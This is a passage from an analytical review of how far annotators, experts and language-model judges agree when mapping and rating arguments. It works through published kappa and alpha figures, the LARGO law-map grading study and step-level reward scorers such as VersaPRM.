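Raw agreement on support links was 92.3%, mostly because the annotators agreed that most pairs had no link. Together with the kappa, that figure implies that any two annotators shared about 60% of the support links that either drew. In the German reviews, raw agreement was 94.1%, but alpha was 0.49 and annotators shared only about 35% of the links. If a project pools the steps from two people's separate maps of such a review for labelling, nearly two-thirds of the pooled steps will appear on only one map.

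The essay annotators rarely confused support with attack. They disagreed more about which unit a premise supports, especially in paragraphs with several claims or long chains of reasons, both of which are common in legal and policy arguments.

Attack links record defeaters, and these collections contain very few of them. The essay annotators marked an average of 0.9% of pairs (about 44) as attacks, and 3% of the links in the full set of German reviews are attacks. Stab and Gurevych also describe a set of 112 short German texts in which 97 of the arguments contain an attack. Three experts annotated those texts with a kappa of 0.83, but the texts were written to order and had at most five units each. Another team got a kappa of 0.43 on real scientific articles.

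### Supplying unstated premises

The joint-reasons map of the resident's letter still has a gap. Saving three minutes at a small risk justifies opening the park only if the minutes are worth the risk, and the resident never says they are. One mapper might fill the gap with "Any saving of time justifies a small risk", which is easy to refute. Another might write "On emergency calls, a few minutes usually matter more than a small risk to walkers", which most people would accept. Whether the step passes then depends on which sentence the mapper adds.

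A mapper can always avoid the choice by adding the premise "If the route saves time and the risk is small, the council should let ambulances in." Adding a premise like this makes any argument deductively valid but, as with the by-law, it only moves the doubt into the new premise.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, tried to make this task more reliable. They looked for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. In one tweet, the writer argues that a vaccine's effect was unproven because Birx, a public figure, said so. The missing premise is that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. To stop annotators from inventing premises freely, the guidelines require each addition to fit a recognisable pattern of argument, usually one of Walton's schemes.

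While developing the guidelines, three annotators worked through four sets of about 40 tweets and met after each one. Their alpha on whether a tweet left anything relevant unstated changed as follows:

| Set | Change before the set | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial training | 0.018 |
| 2 | Annotators write out the premises and conclusion | Higher than in set 1 |
| 3 | A narrower definition of controversial content | 0.454 |
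| 4 | No major change | 0.310 |

Agreement in the first set was barely above chance. Writing out the argument helped, but agreement rose more sharply with the narrower definition, which counted only certain kinds of unstated content about the two topics. Some of the improvement therefore came from making the task easier. Practice may also have contributed, and alpha is unstable on sets this small. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the drop in set 4 to one annotator, whose work deteriorated over runs of consecutive tweets. They left that person out of the main project, in which five annotators labelled 1,482 tweets with an alpha of 0.516.

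All these figures concern whether something is missing. Two annotators can agree that a tweet has an unstated premise but write different premises, as the two mappers of the resident's letter did. In one earlier project that Pastor and Oostdijk review, annotators who filled in missing premises without such constraints had only 32% of their words in common.

Some of the disagreement was still useful for training. In preliminary experiments, models trained on the split of annotators' votes detected enthymemes better than models trained on the majority verdict, and the gain was largest on the tweets that had divided the annotators most. This gives some support to the distributional labels described earlier, which record how a panel divided.

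### Law professors grade maps of Supreme Court arguments

Even if mappers draw different maps, experts might agree on which maps are good. The best-documented study of this in law used LARGO, a tutoring program in which students map oral arguments before the US Supreme Court. In these hearings, an advocate proposes a legal rule, called a test, that would decide the case in the client's favor. A justice may respond with a hypothetical case where the test seems to give the wrong result. The advocate then either explains why the real case is different or modifies the test. LARGO provides boxes for tests, hypotheticals and facts, and several kinds of link between them.

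*Computational Argument as a Diagnostic Tool*, by Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, includes a student's map of the argument in *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior Court*, a case about whether a California court could hear a claim against a Japanese company that made one component of a faulty tyre. The map begins with a test: a manufacturer that sells to a distributor with systematic sales in the United States should expect to be subject to US courts. Next come a hypothetical that challenges the test, facts that distinguish the case from the hypothetical, and a revised test. The student connected the first test to the hypothetical with a general "comment" link, where the model of argument behind LARGO calls for "leads to". Lynch and colleagues still considered the map close to the model in letter and spirit, but a program that checked each link against a reference map would have marked an error.

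Two senior professors from the University of Pittsburgh's law school graded the students' maps. They first mapped the same cases themselves, tried out draft criteria on six maps of a different case, and met to revise the criteria. They then worked independently, without knowing which student had drawn which map:

1. Each professor sorted the maps by general impression into poor, medium and good groups of equal size, and split each group into a better and a worse half. This gave a six-point ranking.
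2. After reshuffling the maps, they graded how much of the argument each one covered, how correctly it represented the argument, and how well the student understood LARGO's model of argument.
3. They graded every test and hypothetical separately.
4. They gave each map an overall grade out of 12.

The grades measure how well a student mapped an advocate's argument. They don't measure how good the advocate's argument was.

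Lynch and colleagues compared the two professors' first impressions using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two people put items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.71 for the 57 maps of *Asahi*, and 0.73 and 0.70 for two other cases with 71 maps each. They also compared each professor's first impressions with the same professor's final grades, and for *Asahi* those correlations were 0.73 and 0.83. One professor's first impressions therefore matched that professor's own final grades only slightly better than they matched the other professor's first impressions. The detailed work between the rounds may have given that professor good reasons to change some grades.

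Pinkwart, Lynch and colleagues, in *Assessing Argument Diagrams in an Ill-defined Domain*, compared the final *Asahi* grades using a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. They first converted the grades of one professor, who had used a 6-point scale by mistake, to the 12-point scale. One professor also graded consistently lower, so they raised that professor's grades until both averages were equal. After these changes and some rounding, the weighted kappa was 0.74.

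Converting the scale was unavoidable, but equalising the averages removes a real disagreement. If x and y are the two sets of grades, a kappa with squared weights equals

κ = 2 cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

Equal averages make the last term zero, which raises any positive kappa. If both professors' grades had a standard deviation of 3 and one professor averaged 2 points lower, a kappa of 0.74 after the adjustment would have been about 0.61 before it. A strict grader and a lenient one can still rank arguments in the same order, which is enough if a project only needs rankings. But a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" depends on each grader's cutoff, and the adjustment hides differences between cutoffs.

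### The middling maps

Pinkwart and colleagues then set aside the maps that at least one professor had given an overall grade between 4 and 8. Kappa rose to 0.83 for the remaining maps, but was only 0.10 for those set aside, not significantly different from zero. They conclude that experts agree about very good and very bad work but differ over what is acceptable in between.

Part of this contrast would appear even if the professors were equally consistent at every level. Suppose two graders differ by exactly two points on every map. On four extreme maps, they give 1 and 3, 3 and 1, 10 and 12, and 12 and 10. On six middling ones, they give 4 and 6, 5 and 7, 6 and 8, and the same pairs reversed. The weighted kappa is 0.91 for the extreme maps and −0.20 for the middling ones, because two points matter less when grades run from 1 to 12 than when they run from 4 to 8. The definition of "middling"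 widens the contrast further, because a map with grades of 3 and 6 counts as middling and so its disagreement can't lower the kappa for the extreme maps.

The result is weak evidence that the professors became less careful or more divided in the middle of the range. It is better evidence that, within the middling group, one professor's grade gave almost no information about the other's, which matters more for training.

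A step scorer most needs good labels for borderline cases. Almost any scorer can learn to tell an excellent argument from a hopeless one, and a capable model will write few hopeless ones. If a legal project copied Lightman and colleagues' strategy of labelling convincing wrong solutions, it would send its labellers the steps on which experts agree least. Careful checking usually settles whether a difficult line of algebra is correct, but it may not settle whether a legal test holds up against a hypothetical case.

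More graders could help. If the middling maps do differ in quality and each grader judges that quality with independent errors, we can treat 0.10 as the correlation between two single graders. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average grades of two panels of n people would then correlate at n/(n + 9). Reaching 0.5 would take nine graders per panel, and reaching 0.74 would take about 26. If the graders disagree about what makes a map acceptable, the averages would become just as stable, but they would measure the balance of opinion on the panel.

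A few disagreements were extreme, such as one map that got 1 out of 12 from one professor and 9 from the other. Lynch and colleagues planned to ask the professors whether such cases came from different readings of a criterion, of LARGO's model or of the legal argument itself. Clearer instructions might not settle a disagreement about the legal argument.

A step scorer would depend more on the grades for individual tests and hypotheticals than on the overall grade. In their early analysis, Lynch and colleagues found signs of agreement on some, but not all, of the detailed criteria. *Can Diagrams Predict Essay Grades?*, by Lynch, Ashley and Chi, reports similar results for psychology students' maps. Its rubric had 14 questions about each map and parallel questions about the essay the student then wrote. In a separate reliability study, trained graders agreed at a significant or nearly significant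 level on all the map questions, which shows only that their agreement probably exceeded chance. The team kept the five questions with significant agreement for both maps and essays, including whether a hypothesis was testable and whether the student explained the relevance of cited work.

They then tried to predict the essay grades from the maps. For the overall quality of the argument, graded from 0 to 1, predictions based on a person's grades for the map had a typical error of 0.206. Predictions based on automatic features of the map, such as its size and any claims without supporting citations, had an error of 0.207, even though these features ignored the text in the boxes. Always guessing the most common grade gave an error of 0.245. The structure of a map is informative, but a scorer trained on graded maps could do well by rewarding well-connected boxes regardless of their content.

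### More than one correct map

Most of these projects try to reduce disagreement until one person can finish the annotation. After measuring agreement on a sample, Stab and Gurevych had one annotator mark the other 322 essays, and Wambsganss and colleagues did the same with 950 reviews. In *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, Cacean argues that this approach assumes each text has one correct map. Trained annotators can follow the same rules without error and still differ about what a unit means, how finely to divide the text and which unit a reason supports. Cacean holds that better rules cannot remove all of this room for interpretation.

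The proposed alternative treats each annotator as a random draw from everyone with the same training. Several annotators map the same text, and a project uses their maps to estimate how common each reading is. If seven out of ten people map the reasons in the resident's letter as joint, the weak step from "the risk is small" to "let ambulances in" belongs to a minority reading, and the project could give it less weight.

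Establishing how far readings vary takes a lot of work. Cacean expects two annotators to be too few in many cases, and a sample of texts is not enough because some texts are much clearer than others. Many people would have to map every text before anyone labelled a step.

A language model could spare labellers some of that work by numbering its steps and listing the earlier steps each one relies on. If it wrote the resident's letter this way, it would have to indicate whether the time saved and the small risk were separate reasons or a joint one. Labellers would still have to find the premises it had left out, and the model would control how much reasoning went into each step.

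## How far people agree on the quality of an argument

Once an argument has been divided into steps, labellers must rate the quality of each one. Few studies outside mathematics measure how well people agree on these ratings, but researchers have collected many ratings of short arguments from debate sites and forums. A short argument has a few premises and a conclusion, much like a step, so these ratings give a rough idea of the agreement a labelling project could expect.

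### The parts of quality

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined theories of argument since Aristotle into a taxonomy with three aspects. The logical aspect, cogency, is how well the premises support the conclusion. The rhetorical aspect, effectiveness, is how well the argument persuades its audience. The dialectical aspect, reasonableness, is how far it helps to resolve the dispute in a way the audience can accept. Each aspect has several narrower dimensions, and the three under cogency are the closest to a step label:

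- A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief.
- A premise is relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion.
- The premises are sufficient if, together, they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

Most people would find the premises in step 3 of the ambulance answer acceptable and relevant, so a dispute about the step would be over whether they are sufficient to support its conclusion. The taxonomy also includes a dialectical dimension, global sufficiency, which is how well an argument answers the objections its author could anticipate. The answer that cites the statute does well on this dimension, and the shorter answer that ends in a penalty does badly.

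Three researchers scored 304 arguments from a debate site on every dimension, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each dimension.

| Aspect | Main dimension | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency 0.44 | Acceptability 0.46, relevance 0.47, sufficiency 0.44 |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness 0.45 | Credibility 0.37, emotional appeal 0.26, clarity 0.35, appropriateness 0.36, arrangement 0.39 |
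| Dialectical | Reasonableness 0.50 | Global acceptability 0.44, global relevance 0.42, global sufficiency 0.27 |

Alpha for overall quality was 0.51. All these figures overstate agreement among the three researchers, because each covers only the two who agreed most on that dimension. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) recalculated four of them using all three researchers and got 0.37 for cogency, 0.31 for effectiveness, 0.44 for reasonableness and 0.44 for overall quality. In an earlier trial by seven researchers with simpler guidelines, alpha was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension.

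Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three raters gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since three people choosing at random among three scores would produce a matching pair 78% of the time, and more often if they rarely used one of the scores.

The alpha for global sufficiency may be low because few of the arguments contained any rebuttal. As a result, 231 of the 304 had a majority score of 1 and only one had a 3, so the raters had little chance to show whether they could tell a good answer to an objection from a bad one.

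Scores for different qualities may also overlap more than they seem to. On average, a rater's cogency scores correlated at 0.81 with the same rater's effectiveness scores and at 0.84 with their sufficiency scores. A rater's effectiveness score predicted their cogency score better than a colleague's cogency score did. The raters may have been recording one general impression under several headings.

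### What each study asked

Lauscher, Ng and colleagues simplified the task for a much larger dataset, GAQCorpus, in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020). Their pilot raters had found the 15 dimensions hard to tell apart, so in the final version raters scored only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, on a five-point scale, with the narrower dimensions turned into guiding questions. Crowd workers and trained linguists rated 5,285 texts from question-and-answer forums, debate forums and restaurant reviews.

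To test the new guidelines, the team had crowd workers rate 200 of the arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues had used, then compared the average of ten ratings per argument with the original expert ratings. Alpha ranged from 0.46 for cogency to 0.55 for overall quality. In an earlier crowd study of the same arguments, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.43.

Agreement on the new texts depended heavily on their source. Alpha between the experts' average scores and the crowd's was 0.42 to 0.53 for question-and-answer forums, 0.31 to 0.33 for reviews, and only 0.11 to 0.21 for debate forums. Sarcasm, irony and rhetorical questions caused much of the disagreement. One post defends censorship on the grounds that free speech would let people challenge "Our Leader's beliefs", and adds that firing squads would be unnecessary if everyone just agreed with him. Three linguists scored its effectiveness as 1,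 5 and 2. A reader who takes the post literally would be scoring a terrible argument for censorship, while one who reads it as satire would be scoring a neat argument against it.

Gretz, Friedman and colleagues at IBM (2019) asked a simpler question and got lower agreement. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, they collected 30,497 arguments of at most 210 characters on 71 controversial topics. Ten crowd workers read each argument and answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion. The average kappa between workers was 0.12.

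Inattention does not explain this disagreement, because in the same task the workers also marked whether each argument supported or opposed the topic, with an average kappa of 0.83. The team had removed careless workers using hidden questions about the argument's side, which probably raised that figure somewhat, but people who agree this well have clearly read the arguments. They differ over whether an argument is good enough to use, and the words "as it stands" combine several judgements in one answer. One of the lowest-scoring arguments favours subsidised student loans "for reach excelent education", and a worker might reject it for its spelling, its grammar or its content.

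The headline figures from the three projects are hard to compare because one is for the closest pair of experts, one for averages of many people and one for individual workers. Romberg and colleagues compare two of the datasets more fairly by calculating alpha between individual raters.

| Arguments | Raters | Alpha, across four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| From the 2017 study | The three experts | 0.31 to 0.44 |
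| From the 2017 study | Student novices | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| From the 2017 study | Crowd workers | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| GAQCorpus | Experts | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| GAQCorpus | Crowd workers | 0.15 to 0.17 |

On this basis, IBM's 0.12 is ordinary for crowd workers. Much of the apparent gap between 0.12 and 0.55 comes from who did the rating and whether the researchers averaged the ratings before measuring agreement. The question put to raters still matters a great deal, since agreement within one task was 0.83 on one question and 0.12 on another.

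### Averaging away the noise

Low agreement has two main interpretations. The first is that every argument has a certain quality, which each rater perceives with some random error. If so, adding raters will solve the problem, and the Spearman–Brown formula, applied earlier to the law professors' grades, gives the number needed.

Suppose the scores of two individual raters correlate at r. If we set the variance of one rater's scores to 1, then r of it comes from differences between arguments that both raters perceive, and 1 − r is error. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part alone but divides the error by k. The share of the variance that is not error, called the reliability of the average, is therefore

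R = r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

R is also the correlation we should expect between the averages of two separate panels of k people.

| Single-rater reliability | Five raters | Ten raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 5 |

The IBM data fit the formula well. Gretz and colleagues randomly split the ten workers on each argument into two groups of five and computed a score from each group. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.42, and the formula predicts 0.41 if we treat the kappa of 0.12 as a correlation.

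Other people also tend to agree with averaged scores, at least when the scores are far apart. The team showed new workers pairs of arguments, asked which was better, and left out pairs on which the workers were closely divided. When the two scores differed by between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new workers preferred the higher-scoring argument in 90% of pairs. When the difference was 0.25 or less, the figure was 66%, so close cases remained difficult, as they did when the law professors graded middling maps.

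Using ten raters per step would be expensive. A dataset the size of PRM800K would need eight million labels, and in law many of those would have to come from lawyers.

### Real differences of view

The other interpretation is that people disagree because they have different and equally legitimate standards. Romberg and colleagues argue for this view, which researchers call perspectivism. They want datasets to keep every individual rating and some information about the rater, so that models can learn how opinion varies. Only 24 of the 103 argument-quality datasets they found included individual ratings. The creators of three datasets had excluded raters for disagreeing with the other raters, which treats an unusual view as a mistake.

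Their strongest evidence comes from comparing groups. They calculated how far a model that perfectly predicted one group's average scores would be from another group's averages. On the 2017 arguments, the experts' averages for overall quality differed from the student novices' by 0.69 points, about a third of the range of scores. The two sets of averages were almost unrelated.

Random error can't easily explain that result. The Spearman–Brown formula gives an expected reliability of about 0.70 for the average of three experts' ratings and about 0.75 for the average of ten novices' ratings. If both groups were judging the same quality, their averages should correlate at roughly √(0.70 × 0.75), or 0.72. The two groups seem to have been judging different things, each fairly consistently. However, the novices may have understood the guidelines differently, so the result is better evidence against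 pure noise than for a difference in values. *Whose Gold?* (2026) also finds large disagreements between pools of raters on individual items, and warns that small leaderboards hide them.

*Will Annotators Disagree?*, a study of values by Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), gives more direct support. The researchers used a dataset in which people named the values behind an argument but did not judge its quality. One argument favours a multi-party system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. The researchers trained models to predict, for each of eight values, whether four annotators would disagree. The best model had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing.

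Random slips by raters would not be predictable, so some features of the arguments must divide people. These could include confusing wording as well as real conflicts of value. A labelling project could use a model that predicts disagreement to send the steps most likely to divide people to more raters, even without knowing the cause.

Some disagreement seems to come from an unclear definition rather than from noise or different values. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two annotators counted the arguments in 50 submissions and reached the same number only once. One consistently found fewer, apparently because of a broader idea of what counts as a single argument. This difference is too regular to be noise, and a clearer definition would probably fix it.

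Researchers sometimes attribute disagreement to subjectivity with more confidence than their data can support. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.188 for crowd judgements of persuasiveness and attributes the disagreement to the subjectivity of the task rather than to noise. It also reports that the overall rankings of 22 debaters were stable. But stable rankings are what we would expect if the disagreement were random and averaging cancelled it out.

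If the differences are real, a stable average can still be a poor label. Suppose raters carefully read this step and score it from 1 to 5: "Crossing the park saves three minutes a call and puts a few walkers at a small risk, so the council should allow it." Those who care most about response times give it a 5, and those who care most about walkers give it a 2. The average is 4.1 in a town where 70% of people belong to the first group (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2), but 2.9 in a town where only 30% do.

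Adding more raters from each town makes its average more precise but doesn't bring the two averages closer together. Both towns' labels could be highly reliable even though no rater in either town thinks the step deserves a 4.1 or a 2.9. A scorer trained on the first town's averages would learn that town's priorities as if they were facts about good reasoning. Even a unanimous panel could be wrong if all its members shared a mistaken belief about the risk to walkers.

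### Agreement from rubrics and training

A detailed rubric and long training can produce much higher agreement. In *Rubric Reliability and Annotation of Content and Argument in Source-Based Argument Essays*, Gao, Driban and colleagues (2019) trained two advanced undergraduates for seven weeks, at ten hours a week, to grade essays by first-year computing students. The trainees wrote essays on the same topics, graded each other's work, and discussed three sample essays with the researchers until they agreed on the grades. The trainees then graded ten essays independently. The correlation between their grades averaged 0.75 across the essays, or 0.89 without one essay on which it was −0.52.

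Those figures probably overstate the agreement. Gao and colleagues seem to have calculated a separate correlation for each essay, across three content scores out of 5 and one argument score out of 10. Both raters will usually give their highest number for argument, which by itself raises the correlation. For example, suppose both raters give 7 for argument, but one gives 3, 4 and 3 for content and the other gives 4, 3 and 4. They disagree on every content score, and one rater's highest is the other's lowest, but the correlation across all four scores is 0.86. A correlation within each essay also doesn't show whether the raters would put the essays in the same order.

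A comparison with the course tutors, who had used the same rubric but had little time for training, was less encouraging. Across all the essays, the trained raters' scores correlated with the tutors' at only 0.34 for argument, compared with 0.69 for referencing. It is much easier to check whether an essay cites its sources properly than whether it argues well. The two trained raters may also have developed shared habits that nobody outside the project would follow.

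Rubrics can raise agreement by clearing up a misunderstanding about the question or by replacing the question with an easier one. Replacing the question is tempting in law, where much of the expected structure is standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students assessed a language model's reasoning about freedom of expression in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each of four standard steps, such as whether the state's interference was lawful, the students marked whether the step was present and then scored how comprehensive it was, from 1 to 5, compared with the court's own reasoning.

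The students found 96% to 100% of the expected steps, depending on the prompt, so they had little room to disagree about which ones were present. But Raina and colleagues conclude that the model's analyses were structurally complete but shallow. A rubric that only checked whether each step was present would have produced excellent agreement and missed the main weakness. Comparing each step with a court's judgment gives raters a firmer basis for scoring its content, though it also favours the court's approach over others that might be equally sound.

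### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of arguments cheaply, and it often gives the same answer every time. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had twelve open models compare 13,952 pairs of arguments, three times each, on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. They turned the results into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each argument a strength γ, chosen so that the probability of argument i beating argument j is as close as possible to

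γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

The small model Olmo2-7B gave identical answers in all three runs, but its rankings had a correlation of only −0.09 to 0.00 with those from human judgements. Consistency over repeated runs is therefore no evidence of good judgement. The best models, Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, had correlations of 0.47 and 0.46 with the human rankings, but agreed far more with each other, at about 0.83.

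That pattern may arise because both models judge quality well and the human rankings are noisy, or because the models share preferences that people do not have. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement between models is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Doing so also requires a measure of how well people agree with one another.

Suppose the scores given by people and models all measure the same quality, with independent errors. If a model's scores correlate with that quality at a, and a person's at b, then two models will correlate at a², two people at b², and a model and a person at ab, which is the square root of the product of the other two correlations. If the actual correlation between models and people is much lower, the models' scores must share some influence that people's scores do not, or people's scores must share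 one that the models' do not.

Mukherjee and colleagues collected the necessary figures, but they studied answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages rather than arguments. Three people and five models scored each answer. The expected correlations in the table come from applying the square-root rule to the study's results.

| What they scored | Between people | Between models | Model and person, expected | Model and person, actual |
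|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The models came closest to the expected figure on task quality, the only one of the three with verifiable requirements. On the other two, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement partly reflected preferences that people didn't share. Averaging more models removes their individual errors but leaves these shared preferences, so the average becomes more reliable without becoming more like human judgement. On a separate set of health questions, further training led models to use more of the scale but barely changed which answers they rated higher.

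By the same calculation, if Ocampo and colleagues' two best models were judging exactly what people judge, the human rankings of arguments would have a reliability of only about 0.27. That would be surprisingly low for rankings based on about 22 comparisons per argument, so the models probably share some tendencies that people don't have. But only one person judged each pair, so the true reliability is unknown. *ArgBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for language models, still uses the ratings of argument quality from 2017 and 2020, and the noise in those ratings limits how high any model can score.

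Some researchers nevertheless take agreement between models as a sign of accuracy. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for judges, four language models ranked the systems under test almost identically (coefficient of concordance 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings). The paper suggests that the rankings reflect real differences in quality, but a shared bias toward long or confident answers could also produce this level of agreement.

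Rankings of whole systems are also easier to get right than scores for individual steps. Raina and colleagues had three recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, apply the same criteria as the law students. The students' average scores for comprehensiveness under three prompts were 3.95, 4.22 and 4.45, and the models' were 3.61, 4.00 and 4.13, which puts the prompts in the same order. But the models' individual ratings matched the students' only weakly, though they were consistent with one another. These ratings might be good enough for choosing a prompt, but a step scorer is trained on individual labels, where the mismatch would remain.

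## Step scorers tested across academic subjects

A scorer trained on imperfect labels might help a model choose better answers, even though people often disagree about the quality of an argument. Two studies from 2025 tested this in fourteen subjects, including law, philosophy and history. *VersaPRM* presents a step scorer for all fourteen, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used the same data to compare step scorers with scorers of whole answers. Both studies took most of their questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and every question had an accepted answer.

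### Scorers trained on mathematics

*VersaPRM* first tested existing mathematics scorers on about 150 questions per subject. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the solutions. Each solution's score was its lowest step score, and a weighted vote added up the scores of the solutions that gave the same answer.

Suppose three of five solutions choose option B, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other two choose D, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote picks B, but a vote weighted by score picks D, by 1.5 to 0.7. If the scorer gave all five solutions the same score, the weighted vote would also pick B, so the improvement over a majority vote measures what the scorer contributes.

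A plain vote among 16 solutions per question gave the right answer to 62.40% of the mathematics questions. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, a scorer trained on PRM800K, raised this by 4.80 percentage points. It added only 0.35 points in law, 0.34 in philosophy and 0.20 in history. Four other mathematics scorers changed the result in law by −0.21 to +1.31 points. There were 145 law questions, so the largest of these changes amounts to about two questions. The scorers helped more in subjects that involve calculation, and two of them added over 3 points in physics.

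### Labels from a model that sees the answer

To train a broader scorer, the team took 5,750 other questions from the benchmark, up to 500 per subject, and had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 solutions to each. Given the accepted answer, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, looked for the first bad step in each solution. It found no bad step in 36,935 solutions and found one or more in 47,163. The team discarded everything after the first bad step.

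The labelling prompt defined three kinds of step:

- **Good:** correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and a reasonable direction to take.
- **OK:** correct and verifiable, but redundant or of little help.
- **Bad:** incorrect, irrelevant, hard to verify or likely to lead to a dead end. A step that contradicts the accepted answer is also bad.

Labellers mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, such as detailed calculations or looking up obscure references. This rule mainly discourages skipped steps in mathematics, but in law it can penalise sound reasoning, because many good steps rest on a case or an exception that takes effort to look up. For example, "no exemption covers this ambulance" may be true, but labellers would have to search the statute book to confirm it, so they would mark it bad. A solution that never considers exemptions may pass. A scorer trained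 on these labels could therefore learn to prefer arguments that don't check for exceptions.

The prompt also gives conflicting instructions about step 3 of the ambulance answer, "so the driver broke the by-law". It accepts a logical approach that turns out to lead in the wrong direction, as this step does. But a labeller who knows that no penalty is due could instead mark the step bad for contradicting the answer or leading to a dead end. The training data would then lose step 4, even though the prompt allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake.

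The team also had a model write 73,829 deliberately flawed steps of five types: contradictions, irrelevant statements, factual errors, false assumptions and misreadings of the question. None of these types covers a reasonable conclusion that fails because of an unmentioned exception. Adding the flawed steps to the training data did not significantly improve the scorer.

To check the labels, the team sampled 30 questions and judged three solutions to each, one the labeller had passed and two it had faulted. They agreed with 83% of the passes and 70% of the faults, and estimated that about 75% of all the solutions had correct labels. The 83% is 25 solutions out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 93%. A random sample of 30 questions would include only two or three on law and about one on philosophy, so these figures provide almost no evidence about the labels in either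 subject.

The team then removed the step definitions and the accepted answer from the prompt and repeated the check. Agreement on the solutions that had originally passed fell from 83% to 7%, while agreement on the others fell from 70% to 62%. If the 7% refers to the same 30 solutions, the labeller now flagged errors in at least 23 of the 25 solutions that the team considered sound.

Both parts of the prompt changed at once, so the result does not show which change made the difference. The definitions may have stopped the labeller from marking redundant steps as errors, or the accepted answer may have shown it which solutions to trust. This matters for law and ethics, where a project can always write definitions but often can't supply an accepted answer.

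Evidence from mathematics suggests that labellers can sometimes work without the accepted answer. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model and tested them on ProcessBench. When the model checked each solution once, the scorers trained on its labels reached an F1 score of 63.9 if it hadn't seen the accepted answer and 66.4 if it had. When the model checked each solution 16 times without the answer and took a majority vote on every step, the score rose to 67.5. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer biases the labeller, which accepts flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and rejects sound ones when it doesn't.

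Repeated checks may help less in law. Voting cancels out random errors, but if the model's training data didn't include the statute on emergency calls, all 16 checks will probably miss it.

### Gains by subject

The VersaPRM scorer is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the team trained first on PRM800K and then on the new labels. The table shows its improvement over a plain vote in six of the subjects, again with 16 solutions per question. The numbers of training questions come from Lee and colleagues.

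| Subject | Training questions | Plain vote (%) | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | Gain with VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 500 | 62.40 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Chemistry | 500 | 58.67 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Law | 500 | 35.93 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 199 | 44.83 | +0.34 | +4.30 |
| Economics | 500 | 62.00 | +0.53 | +2.27 |
| History | 81 | 49.20 | +0.20 | +1.47 |

Law gained the most of the fourteen subjects, at 7.9 points. The abstract of *VersaPRM* compares this with a gain of 1.3 points for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, but the detailed results list 0.35 for that scorer and 1.31 for a different one, Math-Shepherd. The gain in law amounts to 11 or 12 questions out of 145, and the gain in history to about two out of 150. History had the least training data, which may explain its small gain, but economics had as many training questions as law and gained far less.

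Exposure to the benchmark's format does not fully explain the scorer's improvement. To test this explanation, the team trained one version on only the mathematics part of the new data and another on an equally large random mix of subjects. The mixed version did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it.

The scorer may still have learned law rather than how to judge legal reasoning. Its labels came from a model almost nine times larger that could see the accepted answers, so they contained a lot of information about which legal statements are true. A version built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics learned less from the same labels, which the team attributes to that model's limited general knowledge. Legal knowledge is useful in an exam but would help much less in a dispute where everyone agrees on the law and the question is how much weight each reason deserves.

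The benefit was also smaller for a stronger model. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the law solutions, VersaPRM still beat a plain vote, but only slightly.

### Whole-answer scorers on the same data

The *VersaPRM* experiments compared step scorers with one another and with plain voting, but not with an outcome reward model trained on the same data. Lee and colleagues filled this gap by training four kinds of scorer from the same base model:

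- A **direct outcome scorer** reads a solution and returns one number.
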